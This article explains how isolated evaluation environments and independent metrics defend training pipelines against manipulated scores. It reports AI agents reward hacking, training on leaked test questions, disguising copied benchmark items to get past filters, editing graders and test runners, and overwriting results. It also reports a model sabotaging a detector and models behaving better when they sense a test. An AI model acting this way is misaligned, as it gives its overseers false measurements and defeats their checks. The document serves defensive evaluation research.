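# Isolated evaluation environments and independently implemented metrics as a defence against manipulation of the training pipeline

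## How a training run comes to report a score, and who can change it

Machine-learning developers train a model on one set of examples and then measure how well it does on another, usually using the same software for both. A *training pipeline* is the data, code, machines and logs used to train a model and report its score. Anyone or anything able to change the pipeline can therefore raise the score without improving the model. One defence is to test the finished model in an environment that the training side cannot reach, and to compute its score with code written separately from the pipeline's own.

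### From data to reported score

A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into categories. Suppose one is built to name the object in a photograph, out of ten possible kinds. Its developers start with 6,000 photographs and the right answer for each. They set aside 1,000 of these photographs, with their answers, as *held-out data*, which the model must not learn from. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Developers need it because models memorise, so a good result on the training photographs doesn't show whether the model can recognise the object in a new one.

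The *training loop* then works through the other 5,000. It feeds the model a small batch, compares the guesses with the answers, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the guesses slightly closer, and repeats this many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces an attempt, a scoring program gives it a number called the reward, and the loop makes highly rewarded attempts more likely, so a fault in the scoring program affects the model itself as well as the final score.

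When the training loop stops, the pipeline saves the model's weights to a file called a *checkpoint*. An evaluation script loads the checkpoint, runs the model on the 1,000 held-out photographs and passes the guesses to the *metric*. The metric is both the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score and the code that applies the rule. Here the rule is accuracy, the number of right guesses divided by the number of photographs scored. The script writes the result to a log, and that line in the log is the *reported score*. People deciding what to publish or deploy often see that line but little of how it was produced.

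*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) is a benchmark built from these same parts. Each task gives an *agent* (an AI model that acts in steps with tools, such as by editing and running code) a folder with a training script, an evaluation script and a reference version of the metric. The agent may edit all three. The benchmark tracks *evaluator tampering*, which means changing the metric's code, inputs or output so that the score misstates performance, and *leakage*, which means that held-out data or answers reach the training process. Alongside the reported score, Atinafu and Cohen compute a *trusted score* from untouched copies of the code that they keep outside the folder.

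### Who can change the score

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a rogue human or AI model could corrupt the training code, the evaluations or the AI-based evaluators in a pipeline. An agent that is not rogue can also corrupt an evaluation. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the papers, code and data of published scientific benchmarks and told it to improve the reported metric. On 5 of 12 pilot tasks, it gamed the evaluation by scoring only a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose its settings, rewriting the evaluation script or hardcoding the outputs. Zhong and colleagues do not assume malice. Research code often lacks a clear metric or a fixed data split, and an agent trying hard to improve a score will exploit those gaps. Raising a measured score without accomplishing the intended task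 is called *reward hacking*.

An agent can change its score indirectly. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, describe an agent that replaced a download utility on the machine where it worked. When the test setup later called that utility, the replacement installed a doctored test runner that reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task. Checking the tests for edits would not have revealed the change. Houlamy and colleagues conclude that an agent can affect its score through any part of the grading it can reach, including the tools that the tests run, the files they read and the reports they write.

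The model in training can also change its own score if its reward depends on files it can write. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple case in which the model must combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model answers by editing two files, one holding the problem and the other the test, and the training loop rewards it when the test passes. The experimenters separately check the arithmetic against the original problem, and the training loop has no access to the result. Two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, left the test file alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. An independent check therefore needs its own copy of the problem as well as its own code.

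The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that an employee already has the access an outside attacker would have to steal. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its model training. The company then sued him for 8 million yuan (US$1.1 million), accusing him of tampering with code, according to the South China Morning Post. He was accused of sabotaging training, not of falsifying a score, but a person who can quietly alter training code can probably also alter the few lines that compute accuracy.

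Pipelines also run a great deal of code that their owners did not write. In April 2026 the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a library that runs training loops, warned that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained malicious code (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-508*, 2026). In October, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed an attack on LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. The malicious code was in a startup hook that runs whenever Python starts, and it could load further code from elsewhere. Both attacks targeted passwords and access keys, not scores, but code in that position could forge a score wherever the pipeline computes its metric in the same environment.

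Then there is the honest bug, which needs no manipulator at all. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, audited the scorer for a study of AI-written programs after writing up a first analysis, and found four defects:

- One benchmark's tests sat in a function that the scorer never called.
- Another benchmark's tests sat in the file as dead text and never ran.
- Six analysis scripts counted a program as fully correct if it earned more than half of the credit.
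- A submitted program could return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeded.

Each defect could only turn a failure into a pass. A model in training could also learn to exploit the last one. Fetanat fixed all four but dropped the models that had trained against the faulty scorer, because fixing it did not undo what they had learned from being rewarded for wrong programs.

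Mistakes of this kind are not rare. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) found evaluation problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported results on MassSpecGym, a benchmark for identifying molecules from mass spectra. One faulty checkpoint had passed from project to project. A method that relied on it identified 31.75% of test molecules at the first guess, compared with 3.29% with a freshly trained replacement. Feeding in the spectra one at a time instead of in batches of 24 lowered the first figure to 10.73%. The remaining gap is only partly explained. The checkpoint's predictions look like those of a model trained on test data, but Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the inflation from its documented recipe.

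### Four routes from 80% to 95%

Suppose the photograph classifier names 80% of new photographs correctly, and on a clean test would get exactly 800 of the 1,000 held-out photographs right. The pipeline reports 95%. The table shows four ways to get that figure and what a correct second metric would return in each case.

| Route | How 95% comes out | Score from a correct second metric |
|---|---|---|
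| Edited metric code | 800 right, plus 150 near misses that count as right: 950 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Overwritten result file | The metric computes 80%; later code writes 95% | 80%, if it runs the model afresh |
| Hard examples dropped | 158 of the 200 wrong guesses go unscored: 800 of 842 | 80%, if it uses the full list of 1,000 |
| Held-out answers used in training | 750 memorised, plus 80% of the other 250: 950 of 1,000 | 95% |

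An edit to the metric code is the easiest change to expose. If someone changes the rule so that a guess counts as right when the correct answer is among the model's top two, a second metric with the proper rule still gives 80% on the same guesses. The second metric needs its own answer key, because an altered answer file would distort both scores. *RIDAR* (2026), a system for auditing AI research agents, checks whether an agent modified the supplied evaluator, the metric code or the "ground truth", meaning the answers.

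Overwriting the result file changes the reported score after the metric has finished, even if the metric is sound. Houlamy and colleagues report a version of this in SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, where a submitted code change can add a file that overwrites the recorded outcome of every test. A second metric catches the overwriting if it is computed by running the model again. It may miss it if it is computed from the predictions that the pipeline saved, because the same person or program could have rewritten that file too.

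Dropping hard examples also leaves the metric's code unchanged. The error is in the list of photographs, so a second metric that receives the pipeline's list will also divide 800 by 842 and get the same score. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, checks for a reduced test set and for filtered "hard" samples. *RIDAR* also checks whether the agent narrowed the test after an unfavourable result. An evaluator who keeps the full list and counts missing guesses as wrong does not need to detect the omission.

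With leakage, the 95% is calculated correctly, because the model does answer 950 of the 1,000 correctly. Any correct metric will give the same score, whoever wrote it and whatever machine it runs on, but the model is right on only 80% of new photographs. The developers have to block access to the held-out answers before training begins. If they can't, they need fresh test photographs that the training side has never had.

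Real leaks are usually smaller and less direct than 750 memorised photographs. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured several kinds across 2,047 tabular datasets and found that training on copies of test rows could inflate scores the most, though the effect depended on the model's capacity to memorise. Decision trees, which can fit individual rows closely, gained far more from the copies than a simple statistical classifier did. Test answers can also leak through a helper model. Liu and colleagues trained a simulator to generate artificial spectra, then used its output to train a second model that picks the right molecule from a list of candidates. With a clean simulator, the second model ranked the right molecule first 40.31% of the time. When the simulator had trained on the test data and generated spectra for the test molecules, the figure rose to 47.01%. Barring the second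 model's training script from the test folder would not have prevented this. Everything that feeds the training has to be kept from the test data, which is much harder to check than one script's access to a folder.

### The defence in outline

The defence moves scoring outside the training pipeline in four steps: freezing the model, transferring it to a separate environment, scoring it there with independently written code, and comparing the result with the score the pipeline reported.

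The developers freeze the model by stopping training and recording a checksum of the saved file, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends checksums and signed checkpoints to guard against an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. A checksum also identifies which model a score belongs to.

At the *hand-off*, only declared files pass from the training side to the evaluation side. For the classifier, these are the weights and any code required to run the model. The pipeline's metric, saved guesses, list of photographs and result file stay on the training side.

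The evaluation side then runs the model on its own copy of the 1,000 photographs and scores the guesses with its own code. Zhong and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark along these lines after the pilot. Their agent works only with training data and, where available, a separate slice for comparing versions of the model. It submits its code and checkpoints, and a separate evaluator runs them on a test set that the agent cannot read. Running a submission may still mean running code that the agent wrote, which could read the answers or forge a report if it had access to either. Houlamy and colleagues therefore add a further division. In their framework, SplitBench, a trusted grader keeps the answers outside the environment where the submission runs, sends in only the inputs, and scores the outputs.

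The trusted score is 80% and the reported score is 95%, so the developers have to explain a difference of 150 photographs. If the held-out answers leaked, however, both scores would be 95% and the comparison would show no difference. The evaluation side therefore needs control of those answers before the first training step, not just from the hand-off. Atinafu and Cohen tested the two protections separately and found that neither closed the route that the other blocks.

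## How often scores are corrupted, and why rare cases matter

Published rates of cheating by AI agents on measured tasks range from 0.1% of runs to more than 60%. These rates come from different models and tasks, and some include only successful cheats while others include every attempt. Nearly all the published figures concern agents, whose transcripts an auditor can search. For people there are only individual cases, such as the alleged sabotage by a ByteDance intern in 2024. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its large language models and that reports had exaggerated the damage.

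### Agents that train language models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) came close to reproducing a real training pipeline. It asked AI agents to do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Each agent received one of four small language models and had to improve its score on one of seven benchmarks, with ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor and unrestricted internet access. The agent had to write its own training pipeline. It could measure progress on the benchmark with a supplied script as often as it liked, so it had access to the test questions throughout. The rules forbade training on those questions or their answers, editing the script, and submitting a model that the agent had not trained from the one supplied.

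When an agent finished, Rank and colleagues scored its model themselves. A second AI agent, acting as judge, read the first agent's code and looked for forbidden data or a swapped model. Any run the judge flagged received the untrained model's score. The leading agents attempted each of the 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks three times, for 84 runs.

In a later, larger round of tests, the judge flagged five agents for leakage a total of 23 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of those flags, or one for every seven runs. It also had the highest average score, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

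The cheating was more concentrated than the average suggests. Opus 4.6 attempted HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, only 12 times, but those runs accounted for eight of its 12 flags. It never contaminated SmolLM3-3B, one of the four models, which leaves nine HumanEval runs on the other three. If each flag marks a separate run, Opus 4.6 trained on forbidden material in eight of those nine.

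The agents' most common method was to download the benchmark and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. In an earlier round, GPT-5.1 Codex Max did much the same, perhaps by mistake, with BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. The site that hosts BFCL stores the evaluation questions in a subset labelled "train", and the agent often failed to notice what they were, though this doesn't change the effect on the score.

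Other agents disguised the questions as synthetic data (examples made up for training). Opus 4.6 pasted BFCL questions and their correct answers into a data-preparation script, under a comment identifying them as exact copies of samples 69 and 70. With another set of problems, it added "_custom" to the function names and left the logic, descriptions and test cases unchanged. Even a change that small can get past a filter. In a different run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that discarded any training example defining a function with one of more than 70 HumanEval names, but it checked for the exact name followed by a bracket, so adding a suffix would have evaded it.

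Agents also built training data from the evaluation without copying any of it. Opus 4.6 listed the numbers of the BFCL questions its model got wrong and generated examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the grading files of HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and wrote training data to match the themes and marking criteria. It is debatable whether this breaks the rules, which allowed agents to run the evaluation and look at the questions. But a model that has practised on the weaknesses one test exposed will probably do worse on a fresh test, and a search for copied text would not detect the problem. Opus 4.6 also introduced contamination indirectly by training its model on a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval.

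Some agents cheated without touching the test data. After several failed attempts to train its model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official, fully trained version and said so in the script. In early trials, the Codex agent edited the evaluation framework to inflate its scores. Gemini 3 Pro trained a model on conversations in the wrong format, found that the evaluation script would not accept that format, and changed the model's configuration file so that the script would process it as a different kind of model. It disclosed this in its final message. Evaluating in a separate environment would have avoided the edited framework, but the configuration file is normally handed over to the evaluator with the model.

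Rank and colleagues responded to the early trials with stricter instructions and the judge. The instructions did not always hold over a ten-hour run. About two and a half hours in, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use its OpenAI access key to generate training data, but it used the key for that purpose about four hours later, after repeated failures. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss contamination or report it where there is none, and they give no error rate. The judge reads only the code from the run, so it would have little evidence if an agent deleted an incriminating script.

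Rank and colleagues also suggest that more capable agents cheat more, because the top scorer had the most flags. One agent is weak evidence for that, especially since the runner-up scored almost as well and had no flags.

### Why two audits of the same benchmark disagree

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the government. In late 2025, CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman described using an AI tool that reads transcripts to search the centre's old evaluation logs for runs in which an agent had succeeded by cheating. They counted these runs and presented every figure as a lower bound.

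On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents looked up walkthroughs or answers online in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, they fetched newer versions of the code in 0.1% and commented out the checks in 0.2%. On the centre's own version of CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a known security flaw in a server, agents instead crashed the server with a flood of traffic, which the grader accepted. This happened in 4.8% of logs, the highest rate, which suggests that a single loophole can affect more scores than any general tendency to cheat.

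In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode found far more cheating on Cybench. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs, and discarded 23 in which one model failed to make a valid attempt. An AI judge read each transcript, a program searched for patterns the judge had missed, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1%) involved it.

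Much of the difference arises because Hamin and Edelman divide by all logs, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues divide by only the successes in their headline figure. The table compares the audits of Cybench, including an earlier one by Stein, Brown and colleagues that Kouremetis and colleagues cite.

| Audit | Cheating, as a share of successful runs | Successful runs with cheating, as a share of all runs |
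|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | not given | at least 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | 3.4% (16 of 464) | not given |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction | 37.1% (78 of 210) | 15.4% (78 of 506) |
| The same, with a plain ban on cheating | 14.7% (30 of 204) | 6.2% (30 of 483) |
| The same, with a ban, a list and a threat of failure | 5.9% (11 of 185) | 2.2% (11 of 506) |

When both rates use the same denominator, the gap shrinks from more than a hundredfold to about fiftyfold, and with the sternest instruction it shrinks to about sevenfold. The remaining gap has several plausible causes. Dreadnode gave its agents web-search tools and, in the first condition, did not forbid using them to find answers. Its models were newer. It also counted any search that named the puzzle or the competition as an instance of cheating, even if the search found no solution, while Hamin and Edelman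 counted only successes that were due to the cheat.

That last difference affects how to interpret the 37.1%. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 puzzles, 11 of them with some cheating. Under the plain ban it solved 20 and cheated on none. GPT-5.4 went from two clean solutions to nine. Both models had evidently been looking up answers to puzzles they could solve. Across all 22 models, clean solutions rose from 132 with no instruction to 174 with the strictest one. Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold, but that figure assumes that a model could not have solved any of the puzzles it cheated on. The results under their later conditions suggest that the scores overstated the models' ability by much less. Cheating still made the scores unreliable as evidence, because nobody could tell from a successful run alone whether the model had solved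 the puzzle.

NIST takes the view that an agent can invalidate a measurement even if no rule forbids what it did, because validity depends on whether the agent defeated the evaluator's intent, whatever it understood about the rules. That is the right test when the concern is a corrupt score, but someone judging the agent's honesty would want to know what its instructions were.

The instructions also changed how the agents cheated. Between the first condition and the last, runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent searched its own working environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never searched their environment for the answer began to do so. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend such instructions as a low-effort first step that does not replace control of the environment.

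Other reported rates fall between those of the two audits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. The institute counts attempts at cheating, by which it means that a model pursued its goal by doing something that the instructions expressly forbade or that fell outside the scope of the task. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) gives cheating rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

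Rates also depend heavily on the kind of task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models that modified tests or scoring code during software and AI research tasks. According to METR figures quoted by Kouremetis and colleagues, agents did something of this sort in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. The research engineering tasks are much closer to the work of running a training pipeline. They also let the agent see the scoring function, which probably explains part of the difference.

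### Low rates in some of the newest models

Some recent models cheat very little, at least in tests. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports, for 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate at 0.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen, released in the same month, are at 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the rest of the range: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

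These differences are too large for chance to explain, though the exact figures are imprecise. Each scenario ran five times, giving roughly 125 runs per model, so 0.8% is about one cheat. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent has to free space in a shared store, and a model that deleted a file another team was using counted as cheating. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

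A low rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into taking a shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the model's predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a published rate depends partly on how honest a model is and partly on how well it recognises a test, and an agent left alone with a training pipeline may see nothing that resembles a test.

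Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that left shortcuts open. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman attributes this to training that suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. Consistent with this, Kimi K2.5 turned to the official model only after its own training had failed. Thaman also found that simple hardening of the environment cut the rate of cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, with no loss of successful work.

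### How choosing the best run magnifies a rare cheat

A corruption rate near 1% would be tolerable if developers used the average of all their runs, but they usually want the best one, and a single inflated score can determine which run they choose.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write programs for Nvidia's graphics processors and an evolutionary search keeps the fastest. The company claimed that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Outside programmers soon found that some results were false, including a program credited with a 150-fold speed-up that was about three times slower than the code it replaced. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Such exploits may be very rare among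 the programs a model writes, but a search for speed will keep the first one that appears, because a program that skips the work is faster than any program that does it.

Suppose a team trains 200 versions of the photograph classifier and releases the one with the highest reported score. Each run independently has a 1% chance of tampering, and a tampered score always beats an honest one. The chance that all 200 runs are honest is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the team has about an 87% chance of releasing a tampered run. Yet if tampering raises a score from 80% to 95%, it raises the average score of the 200 runs by only 0.15 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

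For n runs and a tampering rate p, the chance that the winner is corrupt is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows this chance for several values of p, including CAISI's lower bounds for Cybench (0.3%) and CVE-Bench (4.8%).

| Tampering rate | 10 runs | 50 runs | 200 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |
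| 4.8% | 39% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A small inflation can be enough to win, so the assumption that a tampered score always wins is not very extreme. If all 200 classifiers had a true accuracy of 80%, their scores on 1,000 photographs would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the highest would be around 83.5%. This assumes that their errors are independent, and scores would vary less if the models failed on the same photographs. A tampered run would therefore need to report only 85% to come first. Even if only half the tampered scores beat the best honest one, which lowers the effective rate from 1% to 0.5%, the winner is still corrupt 63% of the time.

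Rescoring helps a great deal here if the team rescores more than the top-scoring run. On average, two of the 200 runs have been tampered with. If the team computes trusted scores for the top five, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them has not been tampered with. If it rescores only the top run, it will usually find that it has no usable winner.

That estimate holds only if agents act independently, and they do not when they share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, many of which could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it, and 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer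 had rejected one.

Copying of this kind does not change the 87% figure, because one spontaneous cheat is enough to take first place. But the copies fill the places below it, so the top five may all be corrupt. A team that lets its agents learn from one another would have to rescore many more runs, and should probably remove a rejected cheat from the shared record instead of labelling it.

### When training rewards the cheat

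Reinforcement learning selects too, and there a corrupt score shapes the model itself.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when its reward favours cheating. They took a model that had finished only its first stage of training and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program exit early and report success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, chosen because they were open to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged, such as pretending to share its developers' aims.

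One of their tests bears directly on pipeline security. They asked the model, which had earned its reward by defeating a check, to work as a coding agent on a safety research project that included building a detector for reward hacking. In 12% of runs, it tried to sabotage the work by producing a weaker detector.

The documents gave the model a head start, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen unprompted. Training instructions that described cheating as acceptable in that setting didn't change how much the model cheated, but they reduced its other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. That misbehaviour apparently arose because the model had learned to do something it treated as forbidden. Faisal reports that research published by Anthropic in August 2026 again found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

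The timing of a check matters to developers because a trusted score computed after training cannot undo what a model learned from false rewards. For this reason, Fetanat dropped the models that had trained against the faulty scorer.

### What a learner can know about a corrupt reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalises the problem. In standard reinforcement learning, a learner moves between states, receives a reward in each, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The paper gives every state s two rewards. The true reward R(s) is how good the state is. The observed reward is O(s) = C(s, R(s)), where the corruption function C may alter the reward in some states. The learner sees only O(s), but its success depends on R(s).

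In one state of the photograph pipeline, the metric is intact, and the true and observed rewards are both 0.80. In a second state, the learner has edited the metric, which raises the observed reward to 0.95 while the true reward stays at 0.80. From the learner's position in the second state, either the metric is wrong, or the metric is right and the model has improved. Both explanations predict an observed reward of 0.95 on every visit, so no amount of further experience will distinguish them.

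Everitt and colleagues prove that this is a general obstacle. They measure a learner by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best possible policy would. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no learner can bring its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible learner. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every world with true rewards R(s) has a counterpart with true rewards 1 − R(s), and corruption can make the two look identical. The learner then behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to exactly t, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

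To do better, the learner needs some assumption about the corruption, such as that only a few states are corrupt. It can then choose at random among the states whose observed reward is reasonably high, instead of always taking the highest. This method is called quantilisation. In Everitt and colleagues' small simulated worlds, a standard learning algorithm settled in the corrupt state, while quantilising learners collected more true reward. The method also works on the 200 classifiers. A team that picked at random from the top 20, with two tampered runs among them on average, would choose a tampered one about 10% of the time instead of 87%. If no runs were tampered with, the team would get a slightly worse model than by picking the top scorer.

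The other possibility is to change where the feedback comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner gets reports about a state only while in it, so whatever corrupts the state also corrupts the report. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* when the learner can get a report about a state while in a different one. One report from a state known to be safe is then enough. If no state is known to be safe but at most q are corrupt, the learner can go by the majority of reports from 2q + 1 different states (three when q is 1), because at least q + 1 of those reports are correct.

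A metric that runs inside the training pipeline is ordinary feedback. Adding more metrics on the same machine doesn't supply the missing votes, even if different people wrote them, because whoever controls the machine controls them all. The score has to come from an environment that the training side cannot change, which the theorem assumes exists but engineers have to build.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, such as the classifier's answer file or list of photographs. A clean metric that reads those files from the training side prevents only tampering with the function, so the files should move to the isolated environment too. The paper also describes agents designed to judge every plan by their current reward function, which would gain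 nothing by changing it. A developer who uses somebody else's model as an agent can't count on that design, but can still decide where the scoring takes place.

The theory is less useful against leakage, which misleads an outside evaluator as much as an inside one. Most of what the judge flagged in PostTrainBench was leakage, even though Rank and colleagues were already scoring the submitted models themselves. Their agents could access the test questions from the first hour.

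## How an isolated evaluation environment works

Isolation has to cover the whole evaluation, from the state of the machine before the agent starts to the last log anyone sends back. Moving the scorer to another machine protects only the last part, which is too late to stop leaks like those in PostTrainBench.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides the sequence into six steps and sets seven conditions for a trustworthy score. The paper introduces a monitoring layer for benchmarks of AI agents, but the steps fit a training run just as well. The table puts the conditions in plain words and applies them to the photograph classifier.

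| Step | What must be true | For the photograph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Nothing remains from an earlier run | The machine holds no old result files or cached answers |
| Work | Hidden data stays hidden | The training side cannot read the 1,000 held-out photographs or their answers |
| Work | Scoring files stay unwritable | The training side cannot edit the metric or the answer key |
| Hand-off | Only declared files cross | The weights cross, but saved guesses and result files stay behind |
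| Scoring | A failure counts as a failure | If the model crashes on a photograph, it gets that photograph wrong |
| Collection | The score comes from the scorer's own output | The evaluation side never reads the score from a file that the model's code could write |
| Release | Logs and feedback reveal nothing protected | The training side learns the score but not which photographs the model missed |
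| All steps | A pass means what the task intends | A score of 80% reflects an ability to name new photographs |

Zheng and colleagues treat leftovers and released logs as a single condition, so the eight rows represent seven conditions. They formally modelled all but the last condition in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next, and used a checking program to search the model for states that break a condition. They also required at least one honest route to a passing score to stay open, since an environment in which nobody can submit anything would satisfy all the other requirements. The model covers only categories such as "protected" and "declared", so engineers still have to make sure that a particular machine keeps a particular file hidden.

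### A clean start

Evaluators usually run an agent in a *container*, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. They start the container from a saved copy of those files and programs, called an image, and the agent can normally read anything in the image. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) therefore advises task authors to keep tests in a separate folder that the system copies in just before scoring. It also cites an audit of five public benchmarks in which more than 15% of the tasks were open to cheating.

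Answers can remain in less obvious places, such as a project's version history, the record of every change to its code. Houlamy and colleagues mention a model that copied from this history the fix it was supposed to write. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which describes a collection of coding tasks, shows how much work it takes to rule this out. The collection's builders tie each task to the checksum of one exact image. A script searches the version history for stray material and the file system for credentials, and a checklist covers what a script can miss, such as an old file in the temporary folder. The builders also run known correct solutions against the hidden tests to confirm that honest work still passes.

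Cached datasets and old results are the files likely to be left over from earlier work in a training pipeline. If an earlier project left a copy of the held-out photographs on a shared disk, the separation has failed before training starts.

### During the run

Hidden data must stay out of reach and scoring files must stay unchanged the whole time the agent or training loop is running, so checking once is not enough. In the exploits that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, after the agent had done legitimate work. A scan at the start would have found no misconduct, and a check of the final answer might have found nothing wrong.

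Many benchmarks guarantee neither condition. Thaman modelled the unprotected version of the Reward Hacking Benchmark on common practice by putting the scoring script in the agent's workspace. Inspect, the evaluation toolkit of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a better arrangement. According to AISI, it runs outside the agent's container and sends commands into it. But Houlamy and colleagues point out that this still leaves a weakness. When an Inspect scorer has to run the agent's code, it typically does so in the container where the agent worked, alongside any files and processes the agent left there.

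Network access is harder to restrict than file access because most agents need some connection. In Houlamy and colleagues' SplitBench, an agent can reach only the internet domains on a list for its task. A separate program relays its requests to the company that hosts its language model and adds the access key, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere. By default, the relay also blocks that company's web search and its file storage, where one run could leave notes for another. The agent can still reach everything on an allowed domain, including any answers published there, and services shared by several environments can unintentionally connect them.

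### What crosses the hand-off

When the run ends, the evaluation side collects the declared files and moves them into a clean environment. SplitBench compares every file in the agent's permitted folders with the original version, records a checksum for each changed file, and copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the starting image. This stops the attack by the agent that replaced a download utility, because the utility is outside the permitted folders and so isn't copied into the environment where the tests run.

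The stricter hand-off limits which tasks can be used. When Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent benchmarks, introduced separate scoring environments, its developers warned that running processes would not carry over to the scorer's environment and that each task would have to write out everything the scorer needed. Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert 202 existing tasks to SplitBench and succeeded with 180. Of the other 22, 14 were incompatible with the design, for example because the deliverable was a running server or the task set a speed target. On the converted tasks, SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, so the separation changed few results.

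When the deliverable is a model, the default limit on file size may be too low. Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing power and training tools, makes evaluation software that accepts up to 32 MiB of submitted files by default. Its documentation recommends raising this limit for trained checkpoints. A classifier with 25 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 100 MB.

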